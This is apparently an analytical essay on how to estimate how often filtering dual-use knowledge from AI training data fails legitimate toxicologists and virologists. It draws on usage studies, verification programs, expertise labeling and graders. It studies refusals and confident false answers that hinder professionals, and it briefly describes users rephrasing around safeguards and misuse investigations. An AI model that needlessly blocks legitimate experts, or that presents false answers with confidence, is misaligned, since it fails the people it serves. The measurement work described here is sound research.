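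O*NET has no separate occupation for toxicologists. Singulariki's *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists*, a page on a site that republishes O*NET data, lists "Toxicologist" as an alternative title for that occupation, alongside "Anatomist" and "Cancer Researcher." Tools for Humans' *will AI replace medical researchers?* quotes one of the occupation's tasks as "evaluate effects of drugs, gases, pesticides, parasites, and microorganisms at various levels." This task fits toxicology about as well as any in O*NET, but it also fits a trial of a blood-pressure pill, so even a perfectly accurate count of conversations about it would mix the two.

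Virology has the same problem. The tasks in Singulariki's *Microbiologists* include identifying microorganisms in "human, water, and food specimens" and observing how they act on living tissue. Either task could involve yogurt bacteria or a dangerous pathogen.

Adding up every task that could involve toxicology would give a valid upper limit on the subject's share of conversations, but one far too high to be useful. The total would have to include tasks that name no subject, because the classifier can file toxicology conversations under them. In the March 2025 list, for example, analyzing experimental data to write reports has 0.136% of conversations, or 1,327, which could include a virologist's results or an astronomer's. The total would also have to include tasks for physicians, pharmacists and biology teachers, since the toxicologist's question about atropine could be filed under any of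 them.

Task shares are also a poor guide to who is asking. According to Singulariki's page, only 34.8% of the Claude conversations matched to microbiologists' tasks in the January 2026 data were for work. The rest were for coursework, personal interest or unclear purposes. Task shares can also understate a profession's presence. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and linked their answers to their usage, 23% of respondents said they worked in management, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers may be more likely than others to answer surveys, which would explain part of the gap. Still, people often use a chatbot for something other than the core of their job, and a count of toxicology tasks would miss a toxicologist who asks about grant budgets. That omission doesn't matter for D, but it would make a count of professionals using the product too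 low.

### Google's larger sample

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14,653,926 interactions from April 6 to 19, 2026, across the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software. If 0.1% of these interactions concerned toxicology, there would be about 14,700 of them, enough to estimate the share precisely and compare countries. But the study reports its results by occupation, O*NET task and household activity.

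The method makes the subject harder to recover than the Economic Index does. Google's software first strips out personal details, including health information. A classifier then separates work interactions from the rest, and the two groups go through different processing. Summarizing, clustering and labeling then work much as they do in Clio. Finally, Gemini matches each cluster to an O*NET task or, for non-work interactions, to an activity from a US survey of how people spend their time.

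The toxicologist's chat could be misclassified at several of these steps. A question that doesn't mention an employer might count as a personal medical question, and the study would then place it under household life. Even if the classifier recognized the chat as work, the study would assign it the task that best fit its cluster as a whole, and most of that cluster might be about paracetamol.

Iscenko and colleagues discard clusters with fewer than 10 users, count a task as used only if at least 25 users attempted it, and count an occupation only if it has at least 50 users. About a fifth of O*NET tasks met the 25-user minimum, and 29% of detailed occupations had no task that did. These results are weak evidence of demand in a small profession because, as the researchers point out, a group can go unobserved either because it doesn't use AI or because it is too small to pass the privacy thresholds.

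The researchers tested their labels partly by having a model write artificial conversations based on entries in the official lists, then checking how often the pipeline recovered the right entry. They report performance at least as good as human experts', with more uncertainty for narrow occupations. This test is too easy for a dual-use study, because each artificial conversation starts from an official task and so has a correct answer. A real question about how a nerve agent works has no single correct O*NET task, so a classifier can score perfectly on the test without helping anyone count such questions.

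The study's broad results still show why it is risky to apply shares from one product to another. Work made up 14% of use in the Gemini app and AI Mode, compared with about 28% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Anthropic classified around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays in 2026 and just under 50% on weekends, with coursework counted separately, so work could make up a considerably larger share there. The studies differ in dates, units and definitions, so these comparisons are inexact. Even so, a toxicology share measured on a search engine's AI mode would probably be too low for Claude.

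Another Google study took the top-down approach instead of using O*NET. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, examined 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They wrote five categories to suit their question and asked 21 yes/no questions about each conversation. They did this under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one record. The category closest to science, "Educational & Technical Information Media," had 64 clusters and would cover both a diagram of a virus and an infographic about recycling. They didn't set out to measure biology and had no category for it.

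### Whose conversations are missing

Even with better categories, most of these studies, like the published Clio results, would still leave out at least some business accounts.

| Study | Conversations | Products covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million, May 2024 to June 2025 | Consumer ChatGPT | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; API |
| Appel and colleagues | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai consumer plans; API traffic sent directly to Anthropic | Team and Enterprise plans; API traffic through other companies' clouds |
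| Anthropic, June 2026 | Sampled daily, spring 2026 | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code; direct API traffic | API traffic through other companies' clouds; unclear for Team and Enterprise plans |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million, April 6–19, 2026 | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid API | Paid API, including enterprise use through Google Cloud; Google Workspace; the coding tool Antigravity |
| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | 2.1 million, early 2026 | Gemini chats that made or edited images | All other Gemini chats |

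The dates for Appel and colleagues come from the file names that Anthropic lists for its data releases.

Studies that sample stored logs also can't include zero-retention customers, whose contracts bar the developer from keeping their conversations. Hospitals, drug companies and security firms have good reason to want such terms, since their prompts may contain patient records, unpublished compounds or details of a client's security weaknesses.

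When a poison center uses a product that another company built on the Claude or Gemini API, the AI developer may see only that company's account. Iscenko and colleagues had no access to the content of paid API requests and could count them only by country. For Europe, they had no API data that they could classify. Their task results would therefore omit a European laboratory that used Gemini through its own software, whether or not it paid for access.

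These omissions probably shift the published samples away from working specialists and toward the curious public. But not every share is necessarily too low. Novelists and students may ask a consumer product more questions about poisons than doctors ask through a hospital's account, so p could be higher among consumers while q is lower. Adjusting for missing users requires outside information about them.

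### Public transcripts

Outsiders who want to study the subjects of conversations directly can use two collections of real chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues released WildChat in 2024. They gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT on a public website to visitors who agreed to have their transcripts collected. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, has a million conversations with 25 models. Most of them come from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors give the same prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

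Unlike any of the company studies, these sets let researchers read the text, so anyone could repeat an analysis of them. If 0.1% of a million conversations were about toxicology, a search would find about 1,000. A team could have toxicologists label those and a sample of the rest, then measure how many true cases an automated labeler catches and how many harmless chats it wrongly includes.

The public sets could also help estimate g, up to a point. Their recorded answers are of little use because they come from 2023 and 2024 models, but the questions can be asked again. A team could put the same 1,000 questions to two models that differ only in filtering, such as one of the pairs that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and compare the answers. This would show how often filtering causes a failure on questions from real users.

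The main weakness of these public datasets is who typed the chats. People who find a free chatbot on a site for AI developers are likely to be enthusiasts, and Chatbot Arena invites visitors to test models, so someone there who asks how a nerve agent works may only want to know whether the model will refuse. A toxicologist with a patient has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its transcripts, and a security analyst can't paste a client's unpatched flaw into one. Publishing the chats makes them available to researchers but also drives away the professionals whose questions D is supposed to count, and collecting another million chats on the same terms wouldn't fix this.

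Selection also happens after collection, since the openly downloadable version of WildChat leaves out conversations that moderation tools flagged as toxic, meaning abusive or otherwise objectionable. These tools are unlikely to flag a dry question about enzymes, but they may flag one that mentions poisoning a person, as forensic toxicologists' questions often do from the start. A team that wants to test a labeler on legitimate questions that look suspicious would do better to apply for the full version.

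## Identifying legitimate professional users

Once a labeler has found the conversations about toxicology, the analyst needs q, the share that come from legitimate professionals. "Legitimate professional" combines three labels. Expertise is how well the person understands the task, which a labeler has to judge from their writing. Profession is the person's job and employer. Legitimacy depends on what they want the answer for.

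Take the question "Why does bird flu rarely spread from person to person?" Any of these four invented people could type exactly those words:

| Sender | Expertise | Profession | Purpose | Counts toward q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student revising for an exam | Low | Student | Harmless | No |
| Novelist plotting a pandemic | Low | Writer | Harmless | No |
| Virologist preparing a briefing | High | Virologist | Harmless | Yes |
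| Virologist planning an attack | High | Virologist | Harmful | No |

A model given only the question has to label all four people the same way, and even a better model would have to, because the question doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. A longer conversation may help if the student pastes in a worksheet or the novelist mentions a chapter, but it may not help distinguish the other two, who have the same training and vocabulary.

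A profession label describes a person, and an expertise label describes how well that person understands a particular task, but purpose can change from one conversation to the next. If a virologist writes thrillers at weekends, labeling the whole account "virologist" will count their plot research as professional need.

### Judging expertise from the text

In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic inferred both expertise and occupation from the transcripts of about 235,000 people. A model rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never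 used Python is an expert if they specify the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

The rubric would transfer fairly easily to toxicology. A novice might ask whether nerve agents are deadly. An expert might ask whether an oxime, a drug that can reactivate the enzyme these agents disable, is still worth giving a certain number of hours after exposure, and might want the answer checked against a particular guideline.

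A separate classifier sorted users into 23 broad occupation groups, using project context, file names, vocabulary and documents such as legal filings or clinical data. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to check contracts counts as a lawyer. A dual-use study needs a similar instruction, because asking about toxins isn't evidence that someone is a toxicologist. It would also need narrower occupation groups, because the group for life, physical and social sciences includes both virologists and economists.

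The classifier labeled about 70% of sessions and left the rest unlabeled because it found no sign of an occupation. Suppose it labels 7,000 of the 10,000 toxicology conversations in the invented month, and 2,100 of those come from professionals. Then q could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the unlabeled 3,000 come from professionals, to 51%, if all of them do. The range would probably be wider for ordinary chat, where people often type a sentence or two and attach no files.

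There is little evidence that the expertise ratings are accurate. The check against automatic logs described earlier tested the labels for type of work, not expertise. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model "on the majority of sessions", which could mean 55% or 95%. Even when two models agree, they can both be wrong in the same way, such as by rating confident jargon as expertise.

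The ratings are consistent with what happened in the sessions. Each prompt led to about five actions in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 in expert ones. Novices reached "verified success", meaning that the model judged the session successful and found hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. Users rated intermediate or higher did so 28% to 33% of the time. The scale therefore seems to measure something real, but most of the difference is between novices and everyone else. A dual-use study has to distinguish advanced students from working toxicologists, who would both be in the upper part of the scale, where outcomes differ least.

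The correction signal creates a more serious problem for a study of knowledge gaps. A toxicologist who gets a wrong answer may correct it, which gives the labeler better evidence of expertise than if the toxicologist had gotten a good answer and left. If the labeler recognizes 80% of the 300 professional conversations with a gap but only 50% of the 2,700 without one, it will find 240 and 1,350 respectively, and g will appear to be 15% instead of 10%. The bias could also run the other way if a filtered model wrongly "corrects" the toxicologist and the labeler accepts the correction. An analyst can avoid both errors by showing the labeler only what the user wrote before the first answer, but this removes one of the three signals, so the labeler will recognize fewer professionals overall.

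### Employment records and surveys

Employment records can identify a user's profession without the transcript. Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT usage to such records in aggregate to report results by occupation. This kind of match doesn't depend on the length of the question or the user's writing style. But it can't distinguish a virologist writing a briefing from the same virologist writing a thriller, and records go out of date when people change jobs.

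Low coverage is also a problem. If only one account in ten can be matched, the 600 professionals in the hypothetical month fall to 60, and the 150 affected by gaps fall to 15, which may be too few to report. The matched professionals may also be unrepresentative, since staff at security agencies or high-containment laboratories have good reason not to publicize where they work.

Of these methods, only asking users directly draws on what they know about their own purpose. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) showed how a developer can link the answers to logs in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study of emotional reliance on chatbots. In November 2024, they offered an 11-question pop-up survey to users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and tied the 4,076 responses to internal user identifiers. They also used automated classifiers to label conversations from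 the same groups of users, keeping the labels but not the text. The classifiers' results correlated with the survey answers, which is some evidence that both measured the same thing.

Researchers studying dual-use knowledge could ask users whether a question was for work, study, fiction or personal interest, but a random sample of users would include too few of the relevant professionals. If the developer in the invented example has two million users and 600 of them are professionals who ask about toxicology, a survey with 4,076 responses would reach about one of those professionals. The survey pop-up would therefore have to appear only to people whose conversations a topic labeler had already selected.

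That targeting can bias the results, because a question about why someone wants to know about nerve agents looks like the start of an investigation. People may close the box without answering, and professionals may do so more or less often than others. Suppose 10% of professional conversations yield an answer and 5% of the rest do. With 3,000 professional conversations and 7,000 others, the survey will collect 300 professional answers and 350 others, and q will look like 46% when it is really 30%.

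Linking survey responses to usage logs helps detect nonresponse bias. The developer can compare people who answered with people who didn't, by topic, language and length of conversation, and give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. It can't adjust for differences that the logs don't record, which is why Phang and colleagues warn about selection bias. Their survey also appeared only on the web, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. A web survey would also miss a doctor who asks about an overdose from a phone at the bedside. Answers can also be false, since someone planning an attack can tick "work" as their reason for asking.

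### What verification programs check

Access programs check users' profession or purpose before giving them looser safeguards, so a developer could also use their members as a verified cohort. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus models, if safeguards block their cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work".

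Anthropic also verifies scientists for a purpose unrelated to safeguards, which is to decide who qualifies for its discounted or subsidized team plan for laboratories. Anthropic says applicants must be principal investigators or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution, and can then add the researchers in their lab.

| Program | Who can enter | What membership is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
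| Cyber Verification Program | Users with a legitimate defensive purpose whose work the safeguards affect | Purpose, as the developer judged it |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Profession |
| Team plan for scientists | Principal investigators, then the lab members they add | Profession; for lab members, on the investigator's word |

"Verified" therefore means something different in each program, and a study that pooled their members would mix checks on purpose with checks on employment.

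Neither verification program appears to publish how many people it has admitted. The closest public figure is for Project Glasswing, a separate program for finding software flaws, which Anthropic extended to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. An organization might have one analyst using the model or several hundred, so this figure doesn't establish the number of users.

Verified users are useful to study because of their credentials and also because their safeguards are looser. Fewer of their conversations should end in a refusal or a fallback, so a larger share of the remaining failures should come from missing knowledge.

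### Working scientists with unclear purposes

Checking someone's job doesn't establish what they are working toward. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) therefore calls the cases "potential instances".

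One researcher built an atlas of peptides, or short proteins, from the venoms of several animal lineages, and then built a system for optimizing them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, which is plausible because scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. But the atlas also covered peptides that act on targets involved in paralysis, and the work belonged to a state-supported program in a location where international assessments had raised concerns about that class of toxin. A labeler could correctly identify this researcher's expertise and profession and still not know whether the research served medicine, weapons or both.

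A user's institution doesn't always show whether their work is legitimate either. Another case involved a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the research was to take place at a military institute. This was one reason Anthropic investigated, although military laboratories also work on vaccines and the company acknowledges that similar research could improve them.

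Scientists sometimes don't know the real purpose of their own work, so even an honest answer to a pop-up survey about why they asked a question can be wrong. Anthropic cites the Soviet program Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers developing biological weapons believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that safe access requires "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". It reached that view after investigations that used account data as well as conversations. A labeler working from a two-sentence summary has much less information, and Clio's "concern score", which rates how harmful a conversation looks, would be high for a toxicologist as well as an attacker.

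A user's expertise can't substitute for this missing evidence, because neither a high nor a low expertise rating shows that the user is harmless. Anthropic's cases all involve trained scientists, while the national security experts in a survey that Bettelheim and Owens report saw less-skilled actors as the main threat.

### A share for the group

q may still be measurable even if investigators can't determine one scientist's purpose, because the study only needs a share for the whole group and can tolerate errors that an access program can't. Admitting one malicious virologist could be a catastrophic mistake for an access program, while miscounting that virologist's three conversations among 3,000 would put the study's estimate off by 0.1 percentage points.

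This reply holds only if few professionals have harmful purposes, and the evidence for that is limited. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The figure can't be converted to a rate because Anthropic doesn't give a comparable count of other biologists on its platform. The finding does suggest that most research is ordinary even where investigators expect trouble.

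A few heavy users can still distort the estimate for a rare subject. One researcher in the threat report, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If 3,000 of those messages fell in the invented month, at ten per conversation, they would make up 300 conversations, or a tenth of the professional total. Several people can also share an account. In another case, the account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Analysts can cap the number of conversations counted from each account and report q with and without the accounts the developer has banned.

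The two versions may differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. A venom researcher in an unsupported country may have a harmless purpose and a real professional need, but the developer does not intend to serve them. A developer deciding whether to pay for a remedy would therefore leave such people out of q, while a study of how much filtering hinders science would include them.

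Errors about who is a professional are probably more common than errors about intent, which makes them harder to dismiss. Suppose a labeler misses 900 of the 3,000 professional conversations and wrongly includes 900 from students. The errors happen to cancel, so its estimate of q is exactly right. But if students encounter a gap 2% of the time and professionals 10%, the labeled group will contain 210 gaps from professionals and 18 from students. The estimate of g will then be 7.6% instead of 10%, and the estimate of D will be 228 instead of 300. Researchers therefore need to know how often the labeler makes each kind of mistake, but they don't need to identify the conversations involved.

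### Calibrating a labeler on verified users

Verified users are too few and too unusual to represent all professionals, but an analyst can use their conversations to test how well a text-based labeler recognizes professionals. The analyst first selects the domain's conversations with a yes/no topic question, then runs the labeler on those from verified users without telling it who is verified. The fraction it labels as professional is an estimate of its sensitivity, the share of professionals' conversations it correctly identifies.

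The analyst can't use a cohort of professionals to measure how often the labeler wrongly counts students and novelists as professionals. That requires a survey linked to logs, offered to people whose conversations the topic question selected. Respondents who say they were studying for an exam or writing a story serve as the non-professionals. With both error rates, the analyst can apply the labeler to all 10,000 domain conversations and correct the resulting share. The result is an estimate for the group, and no one outside the program or the survey is given a label that anyone would act on.

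The conversations used should ideally come from before the verified users enrolled. After enrolling, they may be using a different model, and they may ask things they had learned to avoid when the safeguards were stricter. Even the earlier conversations will differ from those of unverified professionals, mostly in ways that make the labeler look better than it is.

Members of the Cyber Verification Program don't represent all professionals, mainly because they had to apply. The program is for people whose work the safeguards affect, so it will attract analysts whose requests kept triggering the safeguards and few who spend their days summarizing logs. A labeler that does well on members has learned to recognize professionals who ask about exploits. People whose requests were blocked may also have started opening with their job title and the reason for the question. A labeler will identify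 nearly all of the people who do this, but far fewer of the toxicologists who just type the question.

The programs also favor certain workplaces. A principal investigator at a university fits the rules for the team plan, but a doctor at a poison center or a security tester who works alone may not. Firms with zero-retention contracts will also be missing from the usage data, even if their staff are verified.

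The cohort's membership will also change as the safeguards change. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 can help find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Analysts who only look for flaws therefore have less reason to apply than before, and the cohort will shift further toward exploit work. A sensitivity measurement may be out of date within months, even if the labeler hasn't changed.

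Weighting can correct for observable differences between verified and unverified professionals. Suppose that 80% of verified users' conversations come from research laboratories and 20% from clinics, and that the labeler identifies 90% of the laboratory conversations and 60% of the clinic conversations. Its sensitivity for verified users is 84%. If clinics account for 70% of unverified professionals' conversations, its sensitivity for that group is 69%, and an analyst who used the 84% would undercount professionals. The analyst needs an outside estimate of the mix to make this correction, perhaps from a professional society's membership figures. Weighting by workplace can't correct for differences in how often people mention their jobs, which vary within both laboratories and clinics.

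A second cohort that never applied for special access would be a better check. For example, an association of poison centers could ask ordinary members to let the developer link their accounts to the study. If 100 toxicologists agreed and each had five relevant conversations, the 500 conversations would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 69% to within about four percentage points. The margin would grow to about nine points if each person's five conversations were so alike that the labeler always treated them the same way. Volunteers are also a selected group, but they wouldn't have been selected for triggering the safeguards.

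## Detecting answers that fail for lack of knowledge

After labeling topics and professionals, an analyst still needs to estimate g, the share of professional conversations that hit a knowledge gap caused by filtering. Of the formula's three shares, g is the hardest to measure because a knowledge gap can look like a good answer, whereas a refusal leaves a recognizable record. If the toxicologist is wrongly told that a nerve agent blocks receptors, the log may contain only a clear question, a fluent reply and a thank-you.

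Users appear not to remark on most AI failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out those that ended in an immediate refusal. It flagged some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. In one common type, the "confidence trap," the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

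These figures don't measure how often answers fail for lack of knowledge, because "failure" also covers answers to a different question from the one the user meant. The 79% invisible share also depends on conversation length. In about 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message and never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also sent 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that was nearly inevitable because no user was there to react.

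### Signals in the conversation

The clearest sign that an answer failed for lack of knowledge is a statement by the model such as "I don't have reliable information on how this agent acts." The labeler still has to check what is missing, since the model may lack details of the case, such as the patient's blood results, rather than knowledge of the subject. The larger problem is that a filtered model may give a false answer without saying that it lacks the knowledge, as the coherent but false health answers in Rathi and Radford suggest. A count of statements of ignorance is therefore a lower limit on knowledge gaps.

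User corrections reveal some errors that the model misses. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted negative feedback into four kinds: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. They labeled by hand every follow-up message in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the messages that contained feedback. It found 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

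If the 300 gaps in the invented month followed the WildChat pattern, 63 would be visible or mixed, and a detector with that hit rate would find about 23 of them. A newer model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, but it still couldn't detect corrections that users never typed.

The number of corrections also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof rated how skillfully people used the chatbot in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. For the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The ratings measured skill with AI, not knowledge of the subject, so an excellent toxicologist could be in either group. If toxicologists learn to question a chatbot's answers, corrections will rise even with the same model.

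Comparisons between fields have the same weakness. In the study of invisible failures, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake. A developer that compared corrections from security staff and toxicologists could conclude that filtering hurts security work more, when the security staff only had a quicker way to notice wrong answers.

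Rewording a question is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than correcting an answer, because people reword for many reasons. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for an Instagram profile text and then typed "SHORTER." The user was dissatisfied, but not because the model lacked knowledge. The team tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message, using 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. About 17.8% of the 824 messages followed such an answer.

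The team scored each method by its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that truly expressed dissatisfaction, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26% with only a prompt. Comparing a message with the user's previous one raised one method from 20% to 33%, which suggests that a sudden change in how someone writes gives some information about dissatisfaction. When GPT-5.1 also received the answer the user was responding to, its score fell to 20%. In one case it misclassified an ordinary change of subject as a complaint.

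The dataset is small, and better detectors of user dissatisfaction may follow. But even a perfect one wouldn't measure whether answers are correct, because a toxicologist who believes a false answer isn't dissatisfied.

Abandonment has the opposite problem, since satisfied users leave too. Leaving abruptly was the most common pattern among the failures in WildChat, but a toxicologist who gets the right answer and returns to the patient produces the same log as one who gives up. Anthropic's study of Claude Code avoided this ambiguity by counting a session as abandoned only if it had run into trouble, a model judged that it had failed, and nobody had written any code. By that definition, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions and everyone else 5% to 7%. Because this definition relies on the model's judgment, it can't be used to find failures that the model overlooked.

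### Task-success ratings

Automated ratings of task success seem to avoid these problems because they don't require the user to react. Anthropic added them to its Economic Index in January 2026, using Claude's own assessment of whether it had completed the task. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% for API traffic, where each assessment covered only one request and one reply. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for help with everyday personal matters and 61% for software development.

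Anthropic validated the Claude.ai ratings by comparing them with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. For task success, the model's ratings matched the human's better when it was asked a simple question than a complex one. Anthropic calls its measures directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact. They are therefore accurate enough to compare broad kinds of work, but not to detect a gap that affects one professional conversation in ten.

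The validation transcripts are also poorly suited to testing whether a classifier detects knowledge gaps. They came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, which gave the company permission to read them. Someone who sends negative feedback has usually noticed that something went wrong, so the set probably contains few confident errors that the user believed. A classifier could match the researcher's judgments on all of these transcripts and still miss most knowledge gaps.

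The Claude Code study's measure of verified success is stricter. It requires hard evidence, which can be passing tests, saved changes to the code, or explicit confirmation from the user. For a factual question, only the user's confirmation is available. If the toxicologist replied "Thanks, that explains it" to the false account of nerve agents, the reply would count as evidence of success.

### Why the grader needs the missing knowledge

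A model that grades answers about nerve agents needs training data that covers how they work. If the developer trained the grader on the same filtered data as the model being graded, the grader may accept that model's false answers. Suppose the model gets 96 of 400 questions wrong and the grader flags only 24 of those errors. The developer would measure a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 24%. Filtering more aggressively could then lower the measured rate while raising the true one, because the grader would also lose information it needs to detect errors.

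Potts and Sudhof avoided this problem by using graders much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models they were grading, and they acknowledge that this advantage disappears when the models being graded are the newest ones. Their accuracy check also mostly measured consistency. Two graders working from the same list of signals agreed on 94% of conversations, but two models that both lack a fact can agree on a wrong verdict.

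Giving the grader a correct answer to compare against should help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested AI graders on seven public benchmarks and varied only the information they were shown. That information made more difference than the choice among three graders, even though their prices differed at least tenfold. A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. On news summaries, where many answers are acceptable, it undid most of the benefit of showing the grader the original article. A reference answer would therefore suit questions like "Which enzyme does this agent disable?" better than questions like "How should I manage this patient?"

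A grading model may also ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead and rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

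A filtered grader would face the reverse conflict, between a correct reference and its own false belief. If it believed that nerve agents block receptors, it might mark the textbook answer wrong. But Lee and colleagues found that the problem was worst where the graders' own knowledge was strong, so a grader that had learned almost nothing about nerve agents might readily accept the reference. They didn't test filtered models, so a developer would have to check this before relying on it.

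Someone also has to supply the references. Toxicologists can write them once for a fixed list of test questions, but for thousands of private conversations the developer would need software that finds the relevant passage in a reference work for each question. The developer would then have to check that the software had found the right passage.

Human experts are needed to validate the automated grader, because only someone who knows the subject can find the errors it misses. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when language models took a Polish qualifying exam for judges of public procurement disputes, another model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader will do well in a specialist field. Experts are also needed when the right answer depends on the user's circumstances. For example, whether a reply about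 an antidote was adequate may depend on how long ago the exposure happened and what the clinic had in stock.

Experts have to read the conversations, so the developer needs users' consent, and the verified cohorts described earlier are a natural group to ask. The developer should request permission for all of a user's conversations in the domain over some period, because users who choose which ones to share will tend to choose those where they noticed a problem. The sample will still be small. If 300 consented conversations contain 30 gaps and the automated grader catches 21 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

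### Separating filtering from ordinary weakness

A model may answer wrongly because it lacked the relevant knowledge, misread the question, or reasoned badly from facts it knew. Even an accurate grade doesn't distinguish these causes. One way to check is to repeat the question with a textbook passage that contains the relevant facts, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. If the answer improves, the model probably lacked the knowledge. But this doesn't show that filtering was responsible, since a model can also fail to learn a fact that was in its training data.

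Paired replay, the comparison suggested earlier for public transcripts, addresses the question of cause by sending the same questions to the filtered model and to an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The steps would be:

1. Draw a random sample of professionals' questions in the domain, whether or not the original answers were good.
2. Send each question to both models with the same instructions, tools and settings, and with refusals and safety classifiers switched off as far as possible.
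3. Remove anything that shows which model wrote each answer, and shuffle the answers.
4. Have graders who know the subject mark each one right or wrong.
5. Count the questions that both models failed, that neither failed, and that only one failed.

Suppose a developer does this with 400 questions. The figures are invented.

| | Unfiltered model right | Unfiltered model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
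| Filtered model right | 288 | 16 | 304 |
| Filtered model wrong | 52 | 44 | 96 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The filtered model fails 24% of the questions, but the unfiltered model fails 15%, so most of the failures would probably have happened without filtering. The difference is 9 percentage points. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect it. With b = 52 failed only by the filtered model, c = 16 failed only by the unfiltered one, and n = 400,

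difference = (b − c) / n = 36 / 400 = 9%

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √64.76 / 400 ≈ 2.0%

The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±4 points, so the plausible range is 5% to 13%. If the developer had given each model a separate sample of 400 questions, the interval would have been about ±5.5 points, and narrowing it to ±4 would have taken more than 750 questions per model. Using the same questions for both models narrows the interval because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for any model.

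A g of 9% across the 3,000 professional conversations in the invented month gives a D of 270, with a range of about 150 to 390. The range covers only random variation in which questions the developer sampled, not errors by the graders or in the count of 3,000.

The 9% estimate for g subtracts the 16 questions that only the filtered model answered correctly from the 52 that only the unfiltered model answered correctly. The earlier definition of g seems to count all 52, or 13%, but some of those losses may be due to luck, because each model's answers vary between attempts and small differences in training change which facts it retains. If luck produced the 16 disagreements in one direction, it probably produced about 16 in the other, leaving 36 that filtering caused. But if filtering improved those 16 answers, perhaps by removing misleading documents, then all 52 losses could be real and 13%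 would be the better figure.

A control can help decide between them. The developer compares two unfiltered models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. If each fails about 16 questions that the other gets right, luck is enough to explain the 16. Roland and colleagues repeated training three times in one experiment to measure this variation, but doing so for a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

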